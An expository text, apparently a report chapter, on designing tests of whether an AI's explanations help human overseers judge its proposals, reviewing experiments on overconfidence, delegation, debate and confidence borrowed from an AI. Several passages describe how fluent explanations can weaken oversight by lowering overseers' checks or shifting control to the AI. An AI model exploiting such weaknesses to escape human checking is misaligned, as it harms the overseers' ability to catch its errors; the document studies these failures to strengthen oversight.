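Overseers should know before the session how many points each outcome gains or loses. If passing a case on lost 0.6 points, the threshold would fall to 68 per cent and A would do better to decide every case. If overseers don't know the points, a tester can't tell whether they set their threshold badly or had a different opinion about how bad mistakes are.

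Refusing as a precaution makes sense when wrongly approving an action is worse than wrongly refusing one. Suppose refusing a safe action loses only 1 point, while approving an unsafe one still loses 4. The overseer should then approve if the action is more than 76 per cent likely to be safe, refuse if it is less than 60 per cent likely, and pass it on in between.

The tester can judge precautionary refusals only as a set. If 10 of an overseer's 20 precautionary refusals concerned safe actions, the gains and losses cancel out, so refusing was better than passing on all 20 cases, which would have lost 4 points. If 15 concerned safe actions, the refusals lost 10 points, and the overseer should have passed all 20 cases on.

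Suppose asking for a fact loses 0.3 points, a wrong decision of either kind again loses 4, and the overseer always decides after the reply. Asking then scores better on average than passing the case on if accuracy after the reply is above 82 per cent, and better than deciding at once if the reply raises accuracy by more than 6 percentage points.

Asking is worth more if the overseer can still pass the case on afterwards. Suppose an overseer is guessing, and half of the replies make them 95 per cent likely to be right while the other half don't help. If they always decide after asking, they are right 72.5 per cent of the time and lose an average of 0.675 points per case. If they instead pass the case on whenever the reply doesn't help, they lose an average of 0.025 points, which is better than passing it on without asking. A good question can therefore be worth asking even if the reply often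 doesn't help, as long as the overseer notices when it doesn't.

People don't always find the best threshold, even when they know the payoffs. In one of Arnold and colleagues' experiments, 24 students took three true-or-false tests on which a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. They marked 32 per cent of their answers as guesses, but a signal-detection calculation from their own results put the best rate at 12 per cent. The researchers then told each student how many answers to mark as guesses, but not which ones, and average scores rose from 0.43 to 0.48 points per question. Marking none as guesses would have earned 0.45. The students didn't get closer to the best rate on later tests, but in another experiment, with four options per question, advice based on an earlier test did carry over to a later one. Overseers may also need someone to tell them that they pass too many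 cases on.

### What people do with poor monitoring

Professionals often don't ask for help when they need it. Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* describes an experiment in which 118 general internists each diagnosed two easier cases and two harder ones. They were right on 55.3 per cent of the easier cases and 5.8 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests.

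The doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but not for more second opinions or referrals. They apparently noticed that they lacked information but still thought they should make the diagnosis themselves. They only had to list the help they would want, so the effort of getting it doesn't explain why they asked for so little. A test that counts all requests for help together wouldn't show this difference between asking for information and passing a case on.

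In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) gave nine difficult cases each to 72 medical students, 72 residents and 72 experienced doctors, and measured their confidence by asking how likely they were to seek help. Agreement between confidence and correctness was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was no better among the experienced doctors (0.29) than among the students (0.35). When confidence and correctness disagreed, the residents were overconfident 41 per cent of the time, the experienced doctors 36 per cent and the students 25 per cent.

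In most of the disagreements, therefore, people would have sought help even though they had the right diagnosis. Some of those requests may have been sensible. Friedman and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the person's list, and a doctor who lists several diagnoses still has to find out which one is right.

These studies don't show whether confidence itself affects how often people ask for more information, because confidence usually rises and falls with accuracy. Desender, Boldt and Yeung separated the two in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018), using a visual task in which the evidence was either weak or highly variable. People were equally accurate with both kinds, but with highly variable evidence they were less confident and more often chose to see more before answering. The experiment had 20 participants,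 and a replication with 50 gave the same result. An explanation that makes overseers more confident without making them more accurate would therefore probably lead them to ask less often.

People also need to know their own limits to pass the right cases to an AI. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people classified 100 photographs of animals and objects, each with ten possible labels. People working alone were right 71.7 per cent of the time, and an AI 77.0 per cent. People who could pass images to the AI reached 74.0 per cent, which was not reliably better than working alone. They would have reached 89.9 per cent if they had known exactly which images they would get wrong and passed on only those, so they achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement.

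People were willing to use the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers advised some participants to pass it every image they weren't certain about. These participants passed on 34 per cent of the images, compared with 13 per cent without the advice, but their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.7 per cent compared with 74.8. People passed on the images that felt difficult, but among the images that fewer than 70 per cent of people classified correctly, how difficult an image felt didn't reliably match how often people got it wrong. The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), concludes that people lacked knowledge of their own abilities. That explanation fits the results, but the comparison of difficulty with errors used averages for each image, so it doesn't show how well each person could judge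 their own answers.

Feedback didn't help either. In another experiment, people who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image passed on 12.4 per cent of the images, compared with 12.0 per cent for people who saw neither answer. Accuracy was also about the same in both groups.

The researchers got much better results when they let the AI choose which images to pass to a person. It kept the ones it was surest of, and the pairs were right 87.0 per cent of the time. This arrangement suits image sorting better than oversight, because a person who sees only the cases an AI is unsure about will never catch its confident mistakes.

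## Comparing overseers with and without an explanation

To find out what the explanation contributed, the tester has to compare overseers who read it with similar overseers who didn't. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether the explanation produced good scores. The overseers may have known the answers already, or been more careful than usual because someone was testing them.

### Random assignment and four groups

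A computer should assign each overseer to a group at random. If overseers could choose, those who already doubted themselves might ask for the explanation, and their group would then look less overconfident even if the explanation had no effect. It is also safer to keep each overseer in one group throughout, because an explanation of one case can change how they approach the next. All the groups should judge the same cases. A short practice block before anyone reads an explanation measures how skilled and confident each overseer is at the start.

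| Group | What overseers read with each proposal | What comparing it with the explanation group rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The AI's explanation | |
| No explanation | Nothing more | That they would have done as well anyway |
| Irrelevant text | A text of the same length that has no bearing on the decision | That having something to read was enough |
| Warning | A notice that people overrate themselves at this task | That the explanation only made people less sure of everything |

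Many studies compare an explanation only with no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object to this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* because they expect almost any explanation to please users more than none. They therefore used three groups to study how people learn chess tactics. When players made a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. The second also read an empty sentence, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third also read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

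An irrelevant text is harder to write when the explanation is longer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts of household electricity use, used explanations of other cases instead. These mismatched explanations raised confidence as much as the real ones did. The judges were language models, so the result illustrates what this control can reveal but doesn't show how people would respond. Mismatched explanations can also mislead overseers. A paragraph about a different script may be false of the script in question, and overseers who believe it will do worse than if they had read nothing, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. A true but useless text, such as a paragraph on how the assistant names and stores its scripts, avoids this problem.

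The irrelevant text should match the explanation in length and tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered that confidence.

The warning group matters most when overseers start out overconfident, because anything that lowers their confidence will then improve their calibration. If a pilot session has shown that most people get fewer cases right than they expect, the warning could say so. It should be hard to overlook, since an explanation could too easily outperform a weak warning. Kaustia and Perttula (2012), in *Overconfidence and debiasing in the financial industry*, found that written warnings made finance professionals less likely to think themselves better than average, but did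 little to improve their probability judgments. *Caution! Warnings as a Useless Countermeasure to Reduce Overconfidence?* (2017) describes two experiments in which warnings worked better when they had structured text and an eye-catching, changing display.

A short notice can sometimes have the effect that designers hope an explanation will have. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to help people use a language model's advice. Only a disclaimer about relying on the advice produced the right pattern of confidence, in which people gained less confidence from the advice when they were wrong to rely on it than when they were right to. The notice in the warning group differs from that disclaimer because it is about the overseers themselves rather than the model.

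A tester who wants to know whether an explanation is worth using can compare it with another way of improving calibration, as well as with no explanation. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested three such methods: asking people to think of the opposite answer, having them treat their confidence as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration.

Lowering everyone's confidence harms people who were already underconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites a study in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but, on some tasks, made underconfident ones more underconfident. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial meant to correct inflated self-assessments seems to have led some people who had underrated themselves to overrate themselves. The tester can check for such harm by using the practice block to identify who started out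 overconfident or underconfident, then reporting results separately for each group.

### The comparison to fix in advance

Three comparison groups and five measures allow 15 comparisons. If the explanation had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a tester who makes every comparison and reports the best result will still often report noise. The tester should therefore write down one main comparison before collecting data.

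A test of whether an explanation helps overseers know what they don't understand should have one main comparison, chosen in advance, between the metacognitive sensitivity of the explanation group and that of the irrelevant-text group, with a correction for skill if accuracy may differ. The two groups get equally long texts and equally hard cases, so a difference between them comes from the content of the texts. The second comparison is between the calibration of the explanation group and that of the warning group. A manager who only wants to know whether to show overseers the explanations would instead choose in advance to compare the total scores of the groups with and without an explanation.

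Comparisons with a demanding control group need more people because the difference to detect is smaller. In the study described below, the researchers calculated that they needed 53 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14-point difference in overconfidence. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so if a warning alone accounted for half of those 14 points, detecting the remaining 7 would take about 212 people per group.

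### Estate agents and finance workers

von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on whether explanations improve people's knowledge of their own ability, and reported them in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the source of the loan officer example. Both experiments compared people who saw explanations of an AI's overall logic with people who saw none.

In one study, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats each from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the listing price. The ten agents with the most correct predictions won €50 each. For each flat, the agents chose whether to make the prediction themselves or pass it to an AI that used the same eight features. They couldn't see the AI's prediction before choosing, and they couldn't change their choice afterwards.

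Everyone first saw three example flats with the AI's predicted prices, but not the actual prices. The explanation group also saw charts showing how each feature affected the AI's predictions on average. Flats from the 1960s, for instance, got lower predictions than very old or very new ones. For each of the three examples, the group also saw how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted price. They saw no explanation for the four flats in the test.

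The agents then estimated what percentage of the flats they would price correctly, and what percentage the AI would. They decided which flats to pass to the AI, then priced all four themselves. Passing a flat on therefore saved them no work, and the researchers had a human answer for every case. Nobody received feedback until the end.

For the other experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance. After excluding inattentive participants, they analysed data from 152, of whom 75 had seen the explanations. The participants predicted whether each of 30 borrowers had repaid a loan, knowing that half of the borrowers had defaulted. For every loan, they also stated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The procedure was otherwise similar to that of the first experiment.

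| | Estate agents, no explanation | Estate agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Expected accuracy of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Cases passed to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Final result | Average error €335,426 | Average error €183,929 | 63.2% correct | 66.0% correct |

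All these differences were statistically significant except those in the expected accuracy of the AI. People who saw the explanations were less overconfident, passed more cases to the AI and got better results.

Most of the improvement in the estate agents' calibration came from lower confidence. The agents expected to price 54.2 per cent of the flats correctly without the explanation and 43.7 per cent with it, a drop of 10.5 points. They priced 10.8 per cent correctly without it and 14.4 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. A warning that lowered confidence by the same 10.5 points would have produced about three-quarters of the improvement, but neither experiment included a group that received only a warning.

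Neither study had a group that was given irrelevant text. The agents in the explanation group studied a set of charts and answered a question about them, while the others did not. Complicated charts might make people doubt themselves regardless of what the charts show.

### Confidence on hard and easy loans

The estate agents gave only one overall estimate of their accuracy, so that experiment can't show whether they knew which flats they would get wrong. The finance workers gave their confidence in each prediction, which provides some evidence on this. In an earlier session, the researchers had asked other people to predict the same loans without help. They called a loan easy if at least 70 per cent of those people got it right, and hard otherwise. They then compared the finance workers' confidence on easy and hard loans.

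| | Hard loans | Easy loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the people in the earlier session | 46.2% | 80.5% | 34.3 points |
| Confidence without the explanation | 67.5% | 69.8% | 2.3 points |
| Confidence with the explanation | 61.0% | 66.2% | 5.2 points |

The explanation lowered confidence on both kinds of loan, but significantly more on the hard ones. This widened the confidence gap from 2.3 to 5.2 points, still much smaller than the accuracy gap of about 34 points. If the finance workers were about as accurate as the people in the earlier session, they were about 15 points too confident on the hard loans even with the explanation. On the easy loans they were already about 11 points underconfident, and the explanation increased this to about 14. The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* notes that explanations may lower confidence even when people perform well.

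On a question with two possible answers, someone may be right by luck, so one person's result is weak evidence of how hard a loan was for them. Luck has less effect on the average accuracy of many other people, and that average doesn't depend on what the finance workers themselves learned from the explanation.

But the measure shows only whether people are less confident on loans that most people find hard, not whether they know which of those loans they got wrong themselves. An expert who is good at judging a kind of loan that most people find hard, and is rightly confident, would look badly calibrated. Each person predicted every loan, so the researchers could have calculated type 2 areas from the participants' own answers and compared the group averages. The finance workers also rated their confidence before predicting, when people tend to judge themselves less accurately than they do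 afterwards.

### Decisions without case details

Agents who have studied charts of what drives prices might simply have become better at pricing flats. To test this, the researchers hid the features of one flat in four, and of five loans in 30, until after the person had decided whether to pass the case to the AI. Without the features, people can't tell whether they would get a case wrong. If they still make smaller errors on the cases they keep, they must have become better at the task itself.

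On flats the agents kept after seeing the details, the explanation reduced the average error by about €174,000. On flats they kept without seeing the details, it made almost no difference, with an estimated increase of €718. The researchers conclude that the agents had become better at choosing which flats to keep, not at pricing them. Confidence followed a similar pattern in the other experiment. When the finance workers saw no details, the explanation lowered their confidence by about the same amount on hard and easy loans.

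The comparison is clever but imprecise. Agents kept only 77 flats without seeing the details. The difference between the two effects was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the data don't rule out some improvement in pricing.

Agents who saw the explanation passed more flats in Munich and Berlin to the AI, by 37 and 31 percentage points respectively. The researchers suggest that the charts showed location affecting predicted prices strongly and unevenly in these cities, and that agents took this as a sign that such flats are hard to price. If so, the agents learned something useful about their own limits. But Munich is also expensive, so a 20 per cent mistake there amounts to a lot of money. Handing over expensive flats lowers the average error in euros on the rest, even for an agent who has no idea which flats they would misjudge by the largest percentage.

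### When the AI's logic differs from the person's own

The researchers think confidence fell because agents were surprised. An agent who sees the AI give great weight to something they had ignored may realise that their own method is incomplete. If the AI's reasoning matches theirs, they have no cause to change their view of themselves.

To check this, the researchers asked the finance workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the AI's way of making predictions was to their own. They split the explanation group at 5, the median rating among people who had seen no explanation. Confidence fell substantially among those who reported less similarity, and it fell more on the hard loans. It hardly changed among those who reported more similarity, apart from a slight rise on easy loans.

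This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not assign people to see a similar or a different logic. People who generally doubt themselves may be more likely to say that an AI works differently from them. The researchers compared each half of the explanation group with everyone who had seen no explanation, so a difference in self-doubt between the halves would look like an effect of the explanation. They suggest varying the similarity directly in future experiments.

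*Please take over* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, also makes the finding less certain. It reports that estate agents who knew little about the field passed more flats to an AI with explanations only when the explanation matched what they already believed. Agents with extensive knowledge generally passed more flats to it whether or not the explanation matched their beliefs.

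The AI's logic may also differ from the overseer's because the AI is wrong, in which case the overseer should not lose confidence in their own answer. If an assistant explains that a script is safe because of a setting the user has never heard of, the user may have missed something, or the setting may be irrelevant. A tester can distinguish these cases by including surprising explanations for both right and wrong proposals, and checking that confidence falls only where the overseer's own answer was wrong.

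### Other weaknesses of the study

Each agent priced only four flats, so their accuracy could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. An agent who prices 12 per cent of flats correctly in the long run has a 60 per cent chance of getting all four wrong. This noise makes any individual's overconfidence score nearly meaningless, but it doesn't bias the comparison between groups because it affects both.

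The researchers also estimated how much of the extra use of the AI came from better calibration. After they adjusted for age, experience and other traits, the explanation raised the share of flats that agents passed to the AI by 20.5 percentage points. When they also adjusted for calibration, the effect fell to 15.9 points, so they attributed about 23 per cent of it to calibration. In the other experiment, the share of the effect attributed to changes in confidence on individual loans was about 104 per cent in a similar analysis. A share can exceed 100 per cent when the estimated remaining effect is negative.

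Such a mediation analysis requires stronger assumptions than the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but not levels of confidence. They have to assume that the explanation didn't change something else that accompanied the fall in overconfidence and also led people to use the AI.

The explanation may have affected the estate agents by increasing their trust in the AI. Those who saw it rated their trust 0.93 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the researchers attribute 31 per cent of the extra use of the AI to this increase. They found no sign that trust explains the improvement in the agents' choices of which flats to pass on. A warning group would help here too, because a warning can lower people's confidence in themselves without giving them any information about the AI.

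Even with the explanation, the estate agents did worse than the AI would have done alone. Their average error across kept and passed flats was €183,929, compared with €113,524 when the AI priced every flat. Always choosing the better of the two predictions would have reduced the error to €92,450. Agents could therefore reduce their average error by passing more flats to the AI, even without knowing which flats they found hard. If agents in the explanation group had passed 54 per cent of flats to the AI, but with the same average errors on kept and passed flats as the other group, the overall error would have fallen from about €335,000 to €290,000. The rest of the improvement came from smaller errors on both kept and passed flats, which is better evidence that the agents chose well.

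Explanations also don't always change confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice. Average confidence out of 7 was 5.70 among those who read an explanation of the AI's verdict, 5.78 among those who read an explanation of its uncertainty and 5.78 among those who read no explanation. These participants saw the AI's advice before they decided, as overseers do, whereas the estate agents and finance workers never did.

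### Passing a case to the AI or to another person

In both of von Zahn and colleagues' experiments, people who became less sure of themselves handed more work to the AI. That made sense, at least for the estate agents, whose AI was much more accurate than they were. But an overseer has to check what the AI proposes, and handing a case back to the AI leaves it unchecked.

Other studies have found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone before seeing an AI's recommendation. Each additional point of initial confidence was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated fewer tasks to an AI when they were more confident in themselves, and more when they believed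 the AI was accurate. Each association held after controlling for the other. These are correlations, and confident people may also be more skilled, but they suggest that an explanation can weaken oversight by lowering overseers' confidence in themselves, raising their trust in the AI, or both. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations may transfer control to the AI "under the veil of transparency".

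The same loss of confidence can have opposite effects depending on who receives the case. Suppose an overseer catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors in the cases they examine, and a colleague catches 80 per cent. The AI catches none of its own, and its errors are spread evenly over the cases. If the overseer passes on the same shares of cases as the estate agents did, the shares of errors caught are these:

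| Who receives the cases | Overseer passes on 41% | Overseer passes on 54% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 35% | 28% |
| The colleague | 68% | 71% |

If the cases go to the AI, the overseer would have to catch 77 per cent of the errors in the cases they still examine to make up for examining fewer. An explanation might help them do that, but a tester who recorded only that overseers passed on more of the cases they doubted would count the change as a success whether or not it did.

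Neither experiment let people consult a human colleague, so neither shows where they would have sent their doubtful cases given the choice. Lower confidence may not lead people to consult anyone. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* cites research in which lay people read easy-to-understand science texts. When the researchers described the topic as controversial, readers trusted their own decisions less but were no more inclined to consult an expert. The internists in the diagnosis experiment behaved similarly.

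A test of overseers should therefore offer separate buttons for the colleague and the AI, with a plain label on the AI's button, such as "let the AI's proposal go ahead without my check". Overseers should know roughly how often the colleague is right, as well as the AI's error rate and what they lose by asking. The tester can remove the AI's button in a random half of the cases to see whether overseers then turn to the colleague or approve the action. When reporting the share of unsafe actions that overseers approved, the tester should include those they left to the AI.

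An organisation can also remove that button permanently. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes reserving certain stages of expert work for people, however capable the AI becomes, because people who monitor a highly reliable system grow complacent and miss its errors. Its example is text analysis in social research, where people would keep control of the background knowledge, the categories and the final validation. The equivalent for approving scripts would be a list of actions that always need a human decision, such as deleting files that have no backup.

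## Detecting confidence that exceeds understanding

A fluent explanation can make an overseer feel they understand a case better than they do. A tester can detect this by having overseers apply what they think they know, and by checking whether their confidence comes from the case itself or from how the AI presents it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they understand how everyday things work much better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to describe how it joins two pieces of cloth. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several possible causes. People may mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it does it, notice its visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or count knowledge they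 could look up as knowledge they have.

In the standard test, people rate how well they understand something from 1 to 7. They then write an account of how it works, which must state "precisely how each step causes the next step", and rate their understanding again. The drop between the two ratings measures the illusion of understanding.

Second ratings tend to be lower than first ones even when nothing happens in between, so the test needs a comparison group that rates twice without explaining. Meyers and colleagues included such a group in two of their three experiments. They also asked people to re-rate things they hadn't tried to explain, and those ratings fell too. For example, after trying to explain how a zip works, people gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms.

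When overseers rate their understanding of a case lower after explaining it, they may have lost confidence in general, which a warning could also cause. To check, the tester can ask them to re-rate a case they did not explain. If that rating falls just as far, explaining the first case has made them more cautious but hasn't shown them which of the two cases they misunderstood.

### The test applied to AI explanations

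Chromik, Eiband and colleagues ran this test on explanations of an AI's predictions in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table for up to ten minutes, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI makes its predictions. They then answered eight questions, most of which asked them to predict the AI's estimate for a new borrower, and saw how many they had got right.

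Forty people took part in a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. The online group also rated their understanding before seeing any explanations. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
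| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but people in both groups had learned little. They answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with an expected 1.86 from guessing. Writing an account reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 in the online group. Answering the questions did not reliably lower ratings in either group, so people apparently didn't realize they were doing badly until they saw the results.

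The study had no group that only repeated the ratings, but repetition alone is hard to accept as the explanation because the ratings fell after some steps but not others. The ratings also concerned how the AI works in general, and an overseer might understand that and still not know whether a particular loan is safe.

The way people obtain an explanation may matter as much as its content. *Overconfidence without Understanding* compared three groups of university students, 102 in total, who had to explain the answers to four questions. One group used a custom version of ChatGPT that replied to their requests with texts the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts directly, and the third read nothing. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

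The gap between the prediction and the later rating was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than students who read the same texts without a chatbot. They may have read the replies less carefully, or felt that they had done some of the work by asking questions. The result needs repeating because only 102 students were split across three groups. Still, if overseers will get their explanations in a chat window, testing them with printed pages could overstate how much they will learn.

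### When confidence and accuracy part

Explanations can also inflate confidence in an answer, which is different from the feeling of understanding. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

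| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant rise, without improving accuracy. Because the explanation always came last, some of the rise may reflect the extra time people spent on the puzzle. The five-point scale also means the figures can't show whether people were overconfident to begin with.

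The same research found that explanations helped a great deal on another task, answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people answered the questions with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also read a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, more than the AI itself. They also corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent without explanations. A reader can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, which is harder to do with a paragraph about a picture. The two tasks also used different language models, which may explain some of the difference.

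People's own ratings would not have revealed it. In a separate experiment with the visual puzzles, where the explanations brought no measurable gain over the AI's answer alone, people rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5, compared with 4.40 on the logic questions.

Overseers can also do harm by giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and let them revise their answers after seeing the AI's. About half the participants also saw which features had driven the AI's estimate. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, people switched from right to wrong once per session and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly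 less accurate.

People who found the AI's reasoning more transparent made more harmful switches overall. A statistical model separated this into two opposing effects. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches (a combined coefficient of +0.43).

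These feelings were not assigned at random, and participants reported them after the task, so the model can't prove that transparency caused the switches. The effect of the explanations themselves is even less clear, because the correlation between seeing them and making harmful switches was only 0.11, which could easily be chance with 200 people. A tester can still use the same measure by having overseers answer some cases before they see the AI's proposal, then counting how often an explanation turns a right answer into a wrong one.

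Confidence can also exceed understanding because people take credit for work that the AI did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al.), in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those on the LSAT. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

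Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern flattened or disappeared when people had access to a language model. If the same happens with overseers, a tester can't find the overconfident ones by looking for the least skilled. However, the study didn't test the effect of adding an explanation to the model's answers.

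Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of their work, and that AI improves their work much faster than their understanding. A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues fits this account. Students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did much better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these students did not recognise that their performance had declined.

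In the experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by contrast, explanations left confidence almost unchanged. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment in detail. Each of 208 people saw eight claims, such as one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as was used to build it, along with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. They could open two documents of evidence before deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research. Explanations also had no reliable effect on their trust in the AI or on how often they used its verdicts, whether right or wrong.

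People checked less evidence when they had an explanation, but were just as confident. They opened all the evidence 83 per cent of the time without an explanation, and 55 or 57 per cent of the time with one, depending on the kind of explanation. Their decisions were not measurably worse, perhaps because the explanations summarised the evidence well enough for these claims. An explanation that left out something important could do more damage, so the tester should record which files and sources overseers open and how confident they say they are.

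### Confidence borrowed from the AI

An overseer may pick up some of their confidence from the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 predictions about other people's incomes from short profiles. Participants made the first 40 alone. For the next 40, they still gave their own answer and confidence first, then saw the AI's. They made the last 40 alone again. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and its average confidence was also 80 per cent. The participants were right 64 per cent of the time.

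When the AI joined in, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations. After the AI had gone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations narrower than at the start. Accuracy did not change in any block. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than it was, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. A perfectly calibrated AI can therefore worsen the calibration of a person who knows less than it does.

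In the first block, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later blocks, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. Every participant worked with the AI, so the study can't completely separate the AI's influence from the effect of practice. But people's confidence tended to move toward the AI's, whether it started out higher or lower, which a general rise in confidence with practice wouldn't explain.

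An overseer who adopts the AI's confidence in each case may even make better decisions. Li and Steyvers asked 110 people to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which colour was most common. An AI gave each person its answer and its confidence. For some people, the AI's confidence was a good guide to when it was right, and for others it was a poor one. People made better decisions when it was a good guide, even though the AI told them nothing else about the dots.

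Their mathematical model shows that this can matter more than the AI's accuracy. In one example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time on every kind of case and makes the best use of the AI's confidence. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and has a type 2 area of 0.9, the model predicts that the person will decide correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time but has a type 2 area of only 0.6, the prediction is 75 per cent.

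Confidence borrowed from an AI looks like self-knowledge to a tester. Suppose an AI judges 100 scripts. It is sure about 60 of them and right on 55, and it is unsure about the other 40 and right on 20. An overseer who copies both its answers and its confidence gets a type 2 area of 0.77, slightly better than overseer B's 0.74 in the scoring example, without understanding any of the scripts. This overseer also makes the same decision as the AI in the five cases where the AI is sure and wrong, which are the cases where oversight is most needed.

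The tester can detect the copying by calculating the area separately for the cases where the AI was sure and those where it wasn't. An overseer who copies is equally confident throughout each set, so both areas are 0.5. An overseer who understands something about the scripts should score above 0.5 in at least one set. The tester can also hide the AI's stated confidence in a random half of the cases, and remove phrases such as "I am certain" from the explanations, to see how much of the overseer's sensitivity remains.

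### Judges of AI arguments

Researchers have studied confidence more closely in experiments where people judge arguments by an AI or another expert. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a text that only their advisers could read. When judges were 90 to 100 per cent confident, they were overconfident in every setting. Their calibration was better under debate than with a single adviser, probably because a judge who hears only one side has less reason to doubt it. An overseer who reads an AI's explanation of its own proposal is in the same position as a judge with one adviser.

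Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong language model raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but the judges with a single adviser ended up no more accurate than guessing.

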